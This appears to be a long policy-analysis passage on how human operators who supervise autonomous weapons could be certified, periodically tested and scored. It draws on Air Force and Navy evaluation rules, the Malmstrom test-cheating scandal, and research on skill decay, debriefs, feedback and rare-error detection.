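The U.S. Air Force tests crew members individually. Its MQ-9 Reaper is a remotely piloted aircraft operated from the ground by a pilot and a sensor operator, who runs the cameras and the targeting laser. The crew decides when to attack, so the MQ-9 is not an autonomous weapon. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Aircrew Evaluation Criteria* (2023) sets out what each crew member must do to pass. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircrew Standardization and Evaluation Program* (2021) gives more general rules for all aircrew. Those general rules still apply, since Air Combat Command's supplement to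 them, also titled *Aircrew Standardization and Evaluation Program* (2022), was certified as current in July 2025.

A crew member takes an open-book exam and a closed-book exam, writes out the critical emergency actions from memory, and works through emergencies in a simulator. An examiner then watches the person carry out a mission with real or simulated weapons. The examiner grades most skills as a full pass, a marginal pass or a fail, but grades airmanship and situational awareness, safety, and flight discipline only as pass or fail.

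| Skill | Full pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets (sensor operator) | Finds all planned and improvised targets quickly | Finds fewer than 60 per cent |
| Tracking a moving target (sensor operator) | Keeps it in view throughout | Loses it for good, or lets it leave the view three or more times |
| Timing a missile release (pilot) | Within 15 seconds | More than 30 seconds off |
| Attacks | At least half are valid, with correct procedures | Fewer than half are valid |
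| Disrupted or lost GPS | Adapts without affecting the mission | Cannot adapt, and the mission suffers |
| Decision making | Cross-checks the available data in time and explains decisions | Makes no effort to cross-check |

Some of these numbers are less strict than they look, because an evaluation may include very few attacks. A crew whose attacks are valid only 40 per cent of the time would reach the required half in 64 per cent of evaluations with two attacks. Examiners can also use their judgment, and may award a higher grade than the score warrants if they write down why.

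In the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson described a 17-month evaluation cycle for aircrew. Between regular evaluations, commanders can order a "no-notice" evaluation to sample daily performance. The crew learns of it no earlier than the start of mission preparation. No-notice evaluations are the closest thing in these rules to a periodic performance review, although the crew still knows that an examiner is watching.

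A person who fails must pass another evaluation to regain the qualification. Anyone who gets the critical emergency actions wrong may not fly in their crew position until they pass a new test. For smaller faults, the examiner can explain the error afterwards or order more training, which is complete only when the person shows an examiner, instructor or supervisor that they have corrected the fault. An expired evaluation has much the same effect as a failed one, because the qualification lapses with it.

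### Testing whether crews question the machine

Two skills in the table, cross-checking data before a decision and coping with disrupted GPS, come close to testing whether a crew member will distrust the equipment. Every mission evaluation must cover disrupted GPS. Examiners can also grade how crews handle disrupted communications or a failing datalink, but the U.S. Air Force does not require either.

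Neither skill is quite the same as rejecting a wrong answer. If all the data in an evaluation are correct, careful and careless checkers will reach the same decision. Someone can also check the data but misread them, as a few of Bahner's students did, and an examiner might still give credit for the check. An examiner could meet the GPS requirement by simulating a complete loss of signal, but a plausible false position would be a much better test, because a lost signal gives the crew no wrong answer to reject.

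Target tracking has a similar gap. The sensor operator may track a vehicle by hand or let software do it. The software can lock onto the wrong vehicle and keep it centered in the picture. A good examiner would notice, but the tracking grade depends on keeping the target in view, with no separate mark for catching the software's mistake.

The Air Force could close this gap without rewriting its rules. Examiners are already allowed to assign targets during the flight as part of a scenario they control, and sensor operators must identify a target's key features and what is happening there. An examiner could assign a target whose description does not match what the camera shows and see whether the crew objects, though whether to do this is currently up to the examiner.

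Crews need a separate certification to use automatic take-off and landing. While the Air Force was introducing the function, any instructor certified in it could record a crew member's first certification without a formal evaluation. Commanders may let experienced crews complete almost every part of an evaluation in a simulator, but crew members qualified to land manually must demonstrate those landings in a real aircraft. This requirement protects a skill that crews could otherwise lose by relying on automation. Examiners of the air-base battery could similarly hide the automatic labels for part of a test and ask the operator to identify aircraft without them.

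### Who does the testing

The U.S. Air Force picks its examiners from its most qualified and experienced instructors, who may normally grade only the skills in which they are qualified themselves. A force with a new weapon has no one who is already qualified on it. When an Air Force unit changes to a new aircraft, the commander may appoint a small "initial cadre" of instructors who skip the usual first evaluation, as long as they are already instructors in the same crew position on another aircraft. This is reasonable for flying, because much of the skill carries over. It is riskier for an autonomous weapon, because someone who has taught crews to select targets for ten years may have little experience of supervising a machine that does the selecting.

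Examiners are also not very independent. The head of a squadron's evaluation office reports to the squadron commander, who rates that person's performance and has an interest in good results. Higher headquarters may send its own examiners to test a share of the crews, but this is optional. In the nuclear missile force, the system went badly wrong when commanders cared too much about scores.

### Cheating in the missile force

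In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing test answers by phone. These officers operate nuclear missiles from launch control centres and do not supervise autonomous weapons. The tests were mostly about knowledge of procedures. According to PBS, they covered "emergency war orders", the messages used to target and launch the missiles.

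Each officer took three tests a month, with about 30 questions each, plus a simulator session. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but officers felt they had to score 100. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said commanders had in some cases used the scores alone to decide whom to promote.

Investigators confirmed that 79 officers took part in or knew about cheating on monthly tests at Malmstrom Air Force Base, which had roughly 200 launch officers. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that 67 of them received answers or other test information. The other 12 had sent answers, asked for them without success, or known about the cheating and kept quiet. Phone evidence suggested that the cheating had lasted up to two years. The monthly tests never exposed it; agents came across the answers during a drug investigation of officers.

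Wilson said none of the officers needed the answers to pass, and some indirect evidence supports him. After the scandal broke, 472 officers across the missile force retook the exam and 95.6 per cent passed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reports that this was in line with past results. The retest does not show how the officers who cheated would have done without the answers, and officers who knew the whole force was under scrutiny had good reason to study. But if Wilson was right, the cheating hardly changed who passed. It mainly distorted the ranking of officers already above the pass mark, and that ranking mattered only because commanders had started using it for promotions.

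The inquiry blamed a culture of perfection. The Observer-Reporter quotes its finding that leaders pressed young officers for high scores "while tacitly condoning" acts that helped those who might fall short. Fear of failure also kept officers from identifying and working on their weaknesses, which defeats much of the purpose of testing. Investigators also found that training was no longer separate from evaluation, and even simulator sessions had become evaluations. Constant grading gives officers a reason to hide confusion from the instructors who could clear it up.

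The weak point in this explanation is that the pressure for perfect scores existed throughout the missile force, but investigators found cheating at only one of its three operational bases, Malmstrom. Wilson himself said it would probably never have happened if the Air Force had removed the four officers at the centre of the ring, three of whom were also suspects in the drug case. Reporters at the briefing found this hard to reconcile with talk of a systemic problem. In favour of the systemic explanation, cheating at the other bases would have been much easier to miss, because investigators there relied on asking people, whereas at Malmstrom they had seized phones for the drug case. The four officers also could not have run a ring without dozens of colleagues who wanted the answers, probably because of the pressure for perfect scores.

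The Air Force kept the 90 per cent pass mark but began recording only pass or fail. Wilson also planned to move launch officers to the aircrew model, with a 17-month cycle of written exams, a simulator session and an examiner observing a real shift. The wing commander resigned and nine other leaders lost their posts, including the officer in charge of standardisation and evaluation, though none of the ten had taken part in the cheating. Michigan Public (2014) reported that pass-fail tests were in use by July, and that the head of training said officers were no longer expected to be perfect.

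That was too early to know whether the reform had worked. Pass rates alone could not show this, because they had looked normal while officers were cheating. Recording only pass or fail removes the reason to cheat to turn a 95 into a 100, but an officer who expects to fail still has a reason to cheat.

It also throws away useful information. An instructor who sees only a series of passes cannot tell that an operator has slipped from 98 to 91, or that all the operator's mistakes involve civilian aircraft. A better system for operators of autonomous weapons would give detailed results to the operator and the instructor but keep them out of promotion files. Commanders are the difficult case because they need to know which errors an operator makes, but they often also recommend people for promotion. The service would need a firm rule about what those recommendations may mention, and someone outside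 the unit to enforce it.

Operators could also game a simulator test. A crew that has finished could tell the next one which track is really an airliner, though changing the scenarios would deal with that. An operator who knows that the test always includes false labels could reject every doubtful label during the test and go back to trusting the display afterwards. Unannounced tests with a penalty for rejecting correct labels would do more against this than changing the scenarios.

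### Lapsed certificates in Japan

The U.S. Navy certifies a ship's crew separately in each type of work, such as seamanship or air warfare. Its *Surface Force Training Manual*, from the late 1990s, had the process begin after a major overhaul, so the timing depended on the ship's repair schedule. The crew then went through assessments and training. By the time the ship joined an operational fleet, it was supposed to be "substantially ready" in every mission area and able to run its own training. Some certifications have a fixed interval instead. Navy rules for protecting an aircraft carrier based overseas against terrorism set a 24-month cycle, with no more than 30 months between certifications.

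A cycle that depends on ships coming home works badly for ships that are always deployed. *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017), the Government Accountability Office's testimony to the Senate, described the results. The Navy had four accidents at sea that year, three of them involving ships based at Yokosuka, Japan. Two of the four, the collisions of the destroyers USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain, killed 17 sailors in total.

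In January 2015, 7 per cent of the warfare certifications of cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired. By June 2017, 37 per cent had. More than two-thirds of the expired certifications, or about a quarter of all those the crews were supposed to hold, were at least five months out of date, including some for seamanship and air warfare.

Crews of US Navy cruisers and destroyers based in Japan had no time set aside to renew their certifications. Their planned schedules gave 67 per cent of the time to deployment, 33 per cent to maintenance and none to training, while schedules for those based in the United States gave 26 per cent to training. Navy personnel called the practice in Japan "train on the margins", which meant training while under way or in the short gaps between voyages. USNI News' *Readiness of U.S. Ships in Japan Focus of USS John S. McCain* (2017) reports that maintenance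 waivers were also rising.

These lapses were a predictable result of keeping enough ships available to meet demand. The fleet had shrunk from 333 ships in 1998 to 277, while the number deployed stayed at about 100. The Navy coped partly by basing more ships overseas, increasing the number from 20 in 2006 to 40 in 2017. According to Pendleton, such ships spend more time deployed mainly because the Navy cuts their training and maintenance. Yet under the Navy's own readiness manual, these same ships were supposed to maintain the highest level of training, because they had to be ready for complex operations at any time.

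This evidence doesn't prove that lapsed certificates caused the collisions. Pendleton testified before the Navy had finished its investigations, and his figures describe all the cruisers and destroyers in Japan, not the sailors on watch on the two that collided. A crew whose certificate has expired may still be good, since expiry shows only that nobody has checked the crew lately, and the Vincennes case showed that a current certificate doesn't guarantee a good crew. The lapses were still damaging because, with more than a third of the certificates out of date, the Navy could no longer use them to tell which crews were ready.

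Warnings had little effect. The auditors raised the problem in May 2015. The Department of Defense agreed and reported that year that it had drawn up new schedules, but in August 2017 the schedules for the cruisers and destroyers in Japan were still under review. After the collisions, the Navy ordered a pause in operations for all its fleets and a comprehensive review. By then the department had carried out only one of the auditors' 14 recommendations on these and related problems. The Gettysburg incident in 2024 suggests that operations can still crowd out training, though one ship is little evidence about the whole fleet.

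### Waivers and busy units

The Air Force is stricter about lapses than the Navy was. A pilot whose instrument qualification has expired may fly under instrument rules only with an instructor supervising, whereas the destroyers in Japan kept sailing with lapsed certifications. This is partly because a squadron can take one pilot off the schedule more easily than a fleet short of ships can do without a destroyer. A missile battery is between the two, because its commander can replace an overdue operator only if another certified one is available.

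U.S. Air Force headquarters can also waive requirements for individuals. Air Force Global Strike Command, which is responsible for bombers and nuclear missiles, has let wing commanders extend the period for an evaluation by six months, which would leave almost two years between tests on a 17-month cycle. The Air Force has also dropped a rule against pro-rating MQ-9 training during contingency operations, so commanders can now reduce the required amount to allow for time spent on those operations.

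There is a fair argument for each exception, because a crew that flies combat missions every week gets a lot of practice. But ordinary missions give little practice with rare failures, and the crews that most need extensions are often the busiest and most tired. Examiners may evaluate an MQ-9 crew during a combat deployment, although the U.S. Air Force advises them to weigh the need against the quality of the evaluation.

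A certification scheme for autonomous weapons will need waivers, since a commander under attack can't send the crew away for a test. Waivers would do less harm if each one expired automatically and went on a list that someone outside the unit reads. The service could also restrict the weapon while a certificate is overdue, much as the Air Force restricts the pilot. An overdue crew might run the battery only in semi-autonomous mode, or use automatic mode only with a certified supervisor beside them.

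In a mass attack, this restriction may let missiles through because the battery has to wait for an operator to select each target. The commander may reasonably decide to use automatic mode anyway. That decision should be recorded under the commander's name, so that the operator is not blamed for missing a test that the schedule left no time for.

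## Does repeated testing and feedback improve performance?

The most useful evidence would compare operators of autonomous weapons who go through periodic review with similar operators who do not. It is unclear whether anyone has made that comparison, since armed forces may have done so without publishing the results. The main meta-analyses of skill decay, feedback and debriefing give no separate results for these operators, so the case for periodic review rests on studies of soldiers using older equipment, people in other occupations and laboratory volunteers.

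A periodic review also combines elements that researchers have mostly studied separately: some practice, feedback on what went wrong, and possibly retraining or time away from the console. Evidence that one of these helps does not show that the review as a whole does.

### Screeners, pilots and reactor operators

In some civilian jobs, as in the battery operator's, people spend most of their time watching for something that rarely happens. Airport security has the closest equivalent to seeded trials in routine use. Threat image projection, which many airports in Europe and the United States use, inserts a picture of a fictitious weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners see a message that the weapon was fictitious if they report it, or that they missed it if they clear the bag.

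The software records the share of fictitious weapons that each screener finds, which measures performance on an ordinary shift better than an announced exam would. But a rising share does not prove that the feedback works, because the screener has also looked at thousands more bags and may have started to recognise the pictures in the software's library. An airport could separate these explanations only by switching off the feedback for some screeners and later testing everyone on new images.

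The method would need changes before a missile battery could use it. A screener who is unsure can stop the belt and have someone open the bag, so a fictitious weapon causes a short delay. A fictitious track on a live air-defence console could distract the operator from a real missile, even if it appeared only on the display and could not trigger the weapon.

Airline pilots return to a simulator regularly, usually every six or twelve months. Older programmes repeat a fixed list of manoeuvres, such as an engine failure at take-off. In 2013, the International Civil Aviation Organization published guidance on evidence-based training, which uses accident reports and flight data to choose scenarios. In this training, instructors assess skills such as decision making as well as aircraft handling. Hawley's "tough cases" for Patriot crews are based on much the same reasoning. In the United States,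 licensed nuclear reactor operators must pass an operating test every year and a comprehensive written exam in each requalification cycle, which lasts up to two years.

Tests of pilots and reactor operators produce plenty of grades and pass rates, but these don't show how much worse people would perform on the job without testing. Because the tests are compulsory, there is no ordinary group of untested colleagues for comparison. An armed service starting a review scheme from scratch could get better evidence by introducing it first in randomly chosen batteries and giving all the batteries the same unfamiliar test a year later.

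These intervals are still useful as professional judgment. Regulators chose six months to two years for people who practise most of their job every working day, and an operator who seldom handles a real raid gets much less practice.

### How quickly skills fade

Armies have long studied forgetting because they train many people for tasks those people seldom perform. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes research from 1999 on tank crews' tasks, such as operating the gunner's position or a missile launcher. Skill declined without practice, and simple refresher exercises often failed to restore it. A service therefore shouldn't assume that a simple refresher will be enough for an operator who has failed a test.

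Continuing to practise a task after first getting it right seems to help. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) cites an experiment on taking apart and reassembling a machine gun, in which people who practised more after their first success forgot less.

Arthur and colleagues' meta-analysis collected 189 independent results from about 50 articles, dropped 11 of them as outliers, and pooled the rest. It measured skill loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. People lost almost no skill on the day of training, but they had lost 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the average person was by then doing worse than about 92 per cent of people fresh from training.

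That last figure is uncertain because only three results covered gaps of more than a year, and the paper's table seems to put the loss nearer 1.3 standard deviations. The loss also didn't grow steadily with time. It was about 1.5 standard deviations after one to two weeks but only about 1.0 after six to twelve months, probably because researchers used different tasks at different intervals. Laboratory studies supplied 88 per cent of the results.

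*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of conditions closer to ordinary workplaces, found a much smaller average loss, 0.38 across 111 results, and no clear linear relationship between the length of the gap and the amount lost.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) used more data and found a steadier trend. It pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports, the same collection that Tatel's dissertation analysed. With each month without regular use, accuracy fell by a further 0.08 standard deviations and speed by 0.06. People had lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

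The two monthly rates are not statistically distinguishable, but Arthur and colleagues also found that accuracy fell more than speed, by an average of 1.00 standard deviation against 0.32. An operator who has been away from the console may therefore still be quick but make more errors. Timed drills like those in Patriot's Table VIII could easily miss the extra errors.

Only 66 of the 829 accuracy results in the larger collection came from military and transport tasks, which Tatel combined because there were so few of either. Accuracy faded more slowly on these tasks than on artificial laboratory ones, but the 22 speed results showed no such advantage. Tatel found little evidence that skills fade at different rates in different real-world fields, which is some reason to use the medical results as well. In one study Tatel cites, only 5 per cent of medical students could pass a first-aid and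 basic life-support assessment two years after certification.

The best support for repeated testing in this research comes from comparing studies in which people had no chance to perform the skill during the gap with studies in which they had a few chances, including earlier tests. Accuracy fell about 0.06 standard deviations less per month when people had a few chances, a large difference given the average monthly loss of 0.08. But the two sets of studies may have differed in other ways, Tatel did not separate tests from other practice, and speed showed no clear benefit. Regular tests can reasonably be expected to slow forgetting somewhat, but the size of that estimate should not be relied on.

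These figures may understate the problem for a weapons crew. People relearn quickly, so a score averaged over ten attempts can hide a poor first one. An operator who misjudges the first mislabelled airliner cannot make up for that error by recognising later ones. Tatel tried to use only the first attempt or block of attempts, but many studies did not report it separately.

The larger collection also covers only skills that involve physical movement, such as giving chest compressions or aiming. Pressing the stop button is a physical skill, but deciding whether to press it is mostly a mental one. In Arthur and colleagues' data, mental tasks faded more (an average loss of 1.15) than physical ones (0.75). Tatel found that people retained complex tasks better than simple ones, so the skill of judging a doubtful track might fade more slowly if it counts as complex. Neither meta-analysis shows how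 fast an operator loses the ability to doubt a label.

### Choosing an interval

A simple invented example shows how a service could turn a rate of forgetting into a testing schedule. Suppose an operator makes the right decision on 95 per cent of tracks in a simulator at certification, and on 85 per cent when tested again 90 days later. The service requires 80 per cent. If the score falls exponentially, losing the same proportion each day, then the score after t days is

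0.95 × e^(−kt), where k = ln(0.95/0.85)/90, or about 0.00124 per day.

The score falls to 0.80 when t = ln(0.95/0.80)/k, or about 139 days. With one test a year, the operator spends about 226 days below the standard and ends the year at about 0.61. With a test every 120 days, the operator would score about 0.82, still above the standard, as long as retraining after each test restored the score to 0.95, since testing alone would not restore it.

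The weak point is the assumed shape of the decline. Each row in this table fits the same two scores, 0.95 at the start and 0.85 on day 90.

| Assumed decline | Falls below 0.80 | Days below standard before an annual test | Score on day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, towards zero | Day 139 | 226 | 0.76 |
| Straight line | Day 135 | 230 | 0.75 |
| Exponential, levelling off at 0.75 | Day 180 | 185 | 0.80 |
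| Exponential, levelling off at 0.82 | Never | 0 | 0.83 |

A third test on day 180 would help distinguish the first two rows from the last two. Testing different operators on each date would be better, because an earlier test is also practice and could make forgetting look slower than it is.

Existing research does not establish whether skills decline along a straight line or a curve when people stop practising. Tatel tried both. Curves fitted the speed results no better, and the better-fitting curve for accuracy implied that people would at some point improve without practice, so Tatel used a straight line. That line predicts a loss of about 1.2 standard deviations in accuracy after a year. But the length of the gap explained only about 14 per cent of the real differences between accuracy results, so forgetting depends mostly on the task, the training and the people.

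Small errors in the test can also greatly change the predicted date. If an unlucky test put the operator at 0.85 on day 90 when their true ability was 0.90, the exponential curve based on true ability would not cross the standard until about day 286. A service that tests crews on the day when the average operator is due to fall to 0.80 may also find that about half of the operators are already below it.

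A real job also includes several skills that fade at different rates. The battery's operator checks airliners against flight plans every night and may never forget how, but much less often has to notice that the identification equipment has failed silently. A single score that mixes the two can stay high after the rarely used skill has faded, so the service should base the interval between tests on the rarely used skills whose loss could kill someone. A forgetting curve also leaves out the effect of software updates.

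### After-action reviews

Armed forces have long followed tests and exercises with an after-action review, or debrief, in which the crew discusses what happened, why, and what to change. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined 46 samples from 31 studies. Debriefs improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.54 without three unusually large results.

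The reported improvement of about 25 per cent refers to a move from the 50th to the 75th percentile of the comparison group, not to a quarter fewer errors. The studies also measured different outcomes, from simulator records to supervisors' ratings. The average effect was 0.58 in studies with objective measures and 1.07 in those with subjective ratings, so the lower figure is the safer guide.

In 29 samples, researchers compared the same people before and after debriefs. The other 17 samples had a separate comparison group and showed a slightly larger average effect. This suggests that ordinary practice does not explain all of the benefit, although many of the studies did not assign people at random.

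It is uncertain how well this applies to weapons crews. The method has military roots, but 28 of the 46 samples came from medicine, and Tannenbaum and Cerasoli do not report military samples separately. Medical and non-medical samples gave almost the same result, which is mildly reassuring. Forty samples involved simulated tasks, but the six from real work had an average effect of 0.56, which is some evidence that debriefs also help outside a simulator.

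The average debrief lasted only 18 minutes, so a battery could hold one after every exercise. The evidence on how to run debriefs is less clear. Those with a facilitator had about three times the effect of those without, but only two samples had no facilitator. Video and similar aids made almost no difference. The average effect on team performance was 1.20 when teams discussed their own teamwork, but it fell to 0.55 without the outliers.

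Muñoz and colleagues (2022) cite a later meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur that found a larger average effect, 0.79. It covered 61 studies and a wider range of training outcomes, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. Keiser and Arthur found consistent benefits from objective recordings and from matching the review to the individual or the team. Their finding on recordings conflicts with Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's, but it is based on more studies and fits the Vincennes case, where console data corrected the crew's memories.

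Neither average shows how long the benefit lasts. *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance*, by Muñoz and colleagues, calls research on that question "meager". The evidence is therefore stronger for debriefs after exercises than for any yearly schedule.

A larger problem with using these results to defend performance reviews is that Tannenbaum and Cerasoli excluded performance appraisals from their analysis, because they defined a debrief as a discussion for learning, without punishment. They argue that people share less information and become defensive when a rating may have consequences for them. A review that can lead to an operator's removal from the console has such consequences. It may still be necessary, but the evidence for debriefs does not support it. A service could hold debriefs separately from reviews and keep what people say in them out of certification decisions.

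### When feedback makes performance worse

Feedback in general improves performance less consistently. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, a 1996 meta-analysis by Kluger and DeNisi, combined 607 results. According to the Center for Evidence-Based Management, these came from 131 controlled studies with 12,652 participants. Telling people how they had done improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but worsened it in more than a third of cases. Kluger and DeNisi concluded that chance variation between small studies could not explain the harmful results.

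Feedback about failure and success had similar effects on average, so asking examiners to be more positive would not prevent the harm. Kluger and DeNisi tentatively proposed that feedback becomes less effective as it draws attention away from the task and towards the self. Telling an operator "You accepted the label on track 14 although its altitude did not fit" keeps attention on the task, whereas "You ranked ninth of twelve" can make the operator think about promotion, as exam scores did for the missile officers.

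These studies covered many kinds of tasks, so their average effect is weak evidence about air defence. A service that introduces feedback should measure whether operators' decisions improve, because even with an average effect of 0.41 there is a considerable chance that they will get worse. It should count both the false labels that operators accept and the correct labels that they reject, because feedback only on the first kind of error may teach operators to make more of the second.

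### Crews who never learn the right answer

All this research depends on someone knowing the correct answer. The X-ray software keeps a record of the weapons it inserts, and an examiner knows which engine has failed in the simulator. After a real engagement, a battery's crew often doesn't know the correct answer. If the weapon destroys an object over the sea at night, the crew may never find out whether it was a missile or a drone, or whether it was heading for the base. If the operator stops a shot and nothing hits the base, the object may have been harmless or may have missed.

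The feedback that operators do receive is biased. A crew will hear quickly if it has shot down a friendly jet, but it may hear nothing about the ten times it accepted a wrong label and the object flew out of range before the weapon fired. Because hearing nothing looks like success, an operator could grow more confident without becoming more accurate, and more experience on the console would do little to correct this.

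Simulators can show what each object really was, so the evidence on feedback and debriefs transfers best to exercises. After a real engagement, a review can still establish whether the operator checked the object's label against its altitude and the flight plans, and whether the commander's limits were in force. Reviewers should grade those steps, but not the outcome if nobody knows what the object was. Otherwise they may praise a careless decision because it seems to have done no harm.

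Most tasks in the meta-analyses stay the same between training and the test, so researchers can attribute a lower score to forgetting. In air defence, an enemy who studies the crews may change the task, so a crew can perform worse without having lost any skill. A crew that recognises last year's decoys may score 0.95 in an old simulator scenario and fail against a decoy introduced last week. Airport screeners have a milder version of this problem, since smugglers also change their methods.

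Arthur and colleagues' results suggest how much a change of conditions can affect performance. Performance fell by an average of 0.94 standard deviations when people took the later test under the same conditions as their training, and by 2.07 when the conditions were different. The second figure is based on only four results, none of which may have involved an opponent. Still, the difference is a good reason to draw test scenarios from recent intelligence, and to call crews back when the enemy's methods change, even if their certificates are valid for several more months.

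## How could an operator's control be measured?

To assess how an operator makes decisions, a reviewer needs five facts about each track: how the computer labeled the object, what it really was, what the operator did, why they did it, and how long they took. Equipment can record the label, the action and the time. The operator has to supply the reasons, and the reviewer can be certain what the object was only if someone created the track for a test. The evidence on scoring such records comes from students, radiologists and other people who search images, not from operators of autonomous weapons.

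### Counting both kinds of error

Signal detection theory is a standard way to score people who must pick something out from things that resemble it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats the monitoring of AI systems as this kind of task. For the air-base battery, the thing to detect is a wrong label. The hit rate, h, is the share of wrong labels that the operator rejects. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of right labels that the operator rejects. Over-reliance is then 1 − h, and under-reliance is f. Two further measures combine these rates:

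Sensitivity: d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Response bias: c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity measures how well the operator can tell wrong labels from right ones, and zero means the operator can't tell them apart. A positive bias means the operator leans towards accepting labels, and a negative bias means leaning towards rejecting them.

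In this invented example, three operators judge the same 400 tracks. The computer labels 95 per cent of them correctly, so 20 labels are wrong.

| Operator | Wrong labels rejected (of 20) | Right labels rejected (of 380) | Overall accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 14 | 19 | 93.75% | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| Suspicious | 18 | 76 | 80.5% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 95% | Undefined | Undefined |

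A service that ranked operators by accuracy would put the operator who approves everything at the top, even though that operator exercises no control.

The trusting and suspicious operators are about equally good at telling wrong labels from right ones (for the trusting one, d′ = 0.524 + 1.645). They differ in how much evidence they want before rejecting a label, and which of them is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) gives the usual formula for the best threshold. When one label in 20 is wrong, a neutral operator (c = 0) is ideal only if accepting a wrong label is 19 times as bad as rejecting a right one. The commander has to decide how bad each error is before an examiner can call any operator too trusting.

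The last row has no d′ because z(0) is infinite. A common correction replaces a rate of zero with 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) used this correction. In this example, it would give the operator who approves everything a d′ of about 1.0, nearly half the others' score, only because there are far more right labels than wrong ones. Examiners should therefore read the raw counts before d′.

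A single hit rate can also hide a serious weakness. Accepting a wrong label may kill passengers if an airliner is labelled "missile", or people at the base if a missile is labelled "airliner". Douer and Meyer describe people's responses to an alarm and to an "all clear" as somewhat independent, and Bahner's students learned to catch each kind of failure separately. A review should therefore score operators separately on the two kinds of label.

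### Response times and reasons

A correct rejection is useless once the interceptor has hit its target, so an examiner should count a late rejection as an acceptance. An operator who approves clear and doubtful tracks equally fast may not be checking why a track is doubtful, though an expert may be able to judge even doubtful tracks quickly. In automatic mode, accepting a label leaves no response time to measure, but the examiner can record which readouts the operator opened.

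Asking operators to explain their decisions helps to separate skill from luck. An operator who says "it felt wrong" may press the same button as one who says "it was climbing in the airliners' corridor", but the second answer is better evidence that the operator will catch the next mislabelled airliner. The author of a scenario could list the clues in advance, and two graders could score the operator's explanation against the list. They should ask for the explanation after the session, since a question during it would prompt the operator to check. They should also compare the explanation with the console recording, because people can sincerely misremember, as the Vincennes crew did.

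A poor score may still be due to a badly designed interface or too little time to see the information. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists both as obstacles to detection.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose a service wants to be 95 per cent confident that an operator misses fewer than 5 per cent of wrong labels. An operator who misses exactly 5 per cent will catch n wrong labels in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 when n is 59. The operator must therefore catch 59 wrong labels planted in the test without a miss. If one case in 20 has a wrong label, the test needs 1,180 cases, which take about 6.6 hours at 20 seconds each. If one miss is allowed, the test needs 93 wrong labels and takes more than ten hours.

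This calculation assumes that the operator is equally likely to miss each error, that one miss does not affect the next, and that seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. The first two assumptions are doubtful in a test that lasts most of a working day, because operators tire and become more careful after they learn of a mistake. The third matters most, because if the seeded errors are too easy, even a thousand of them will not show how the operator would handle a real one.

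The test would also fail many good operators. Someone who misses only 2 per cent of wrong labels has about a 30 per cent chance of catching 59 in a row. A short test is a poor way to prove that someone is excellent but a reasonable way to find seriously unreliable operators, since someone who misses 30 per cent of wrong labels has less than a 3 per cent chance of catching even ten in a row.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

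Examiners could shorten the test by mislabelling more of the cases. If half the labels were wrong, 118 cases would include 59 errors and take about 40 minutes. But people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues first measured it in visual search, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. When the share of images that contained a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent, misses rose from 7 to 30 per cent.

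*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested the effect on professionals at work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at a large hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 to about 1 per cent, and no radiologist reported noticing an inserted case. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed at work.

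The radiologists also knew in the laboratory that they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on them, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. The result is still a strong reason not to use a test with many wrong labels to predict performance on an ordinary shift. An operator who misses 12 per cent of wrong labels in the simulator could miss far more at the console.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. That average may be too high, because smaller studies found larger shifts, which may mean researchers left weaker results unpublished. Few of the studies used targets rarer than one in 100, and a missile battery's wrong labels may be much rarer than that.

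Some of this shift is sensible, because a doubtful label is more likely to be right when nearly all labels are right. But a rough calculation from the radiologists' combined results gives a d′ of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 at work, so they may also have been examining the images less well. One possible reason, given in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, is that people disengage from the task more often when targets are rare.

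All these studies concern rare objects in images. Applying their findings to rare wrong labels on a radar display is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because research on complacency supports it.

Feedback can make the problem worse. The shift towards reporting nothing was larger when researchers told people after every trial whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. An examiner who tells a battery operator 19 times out of 20 that accepting the label was correct may be teaching the operator to accept the next one. Giving the results at the end of a session seems safer, although Caruso and colleagues had data on delayed feedback from only one publication.

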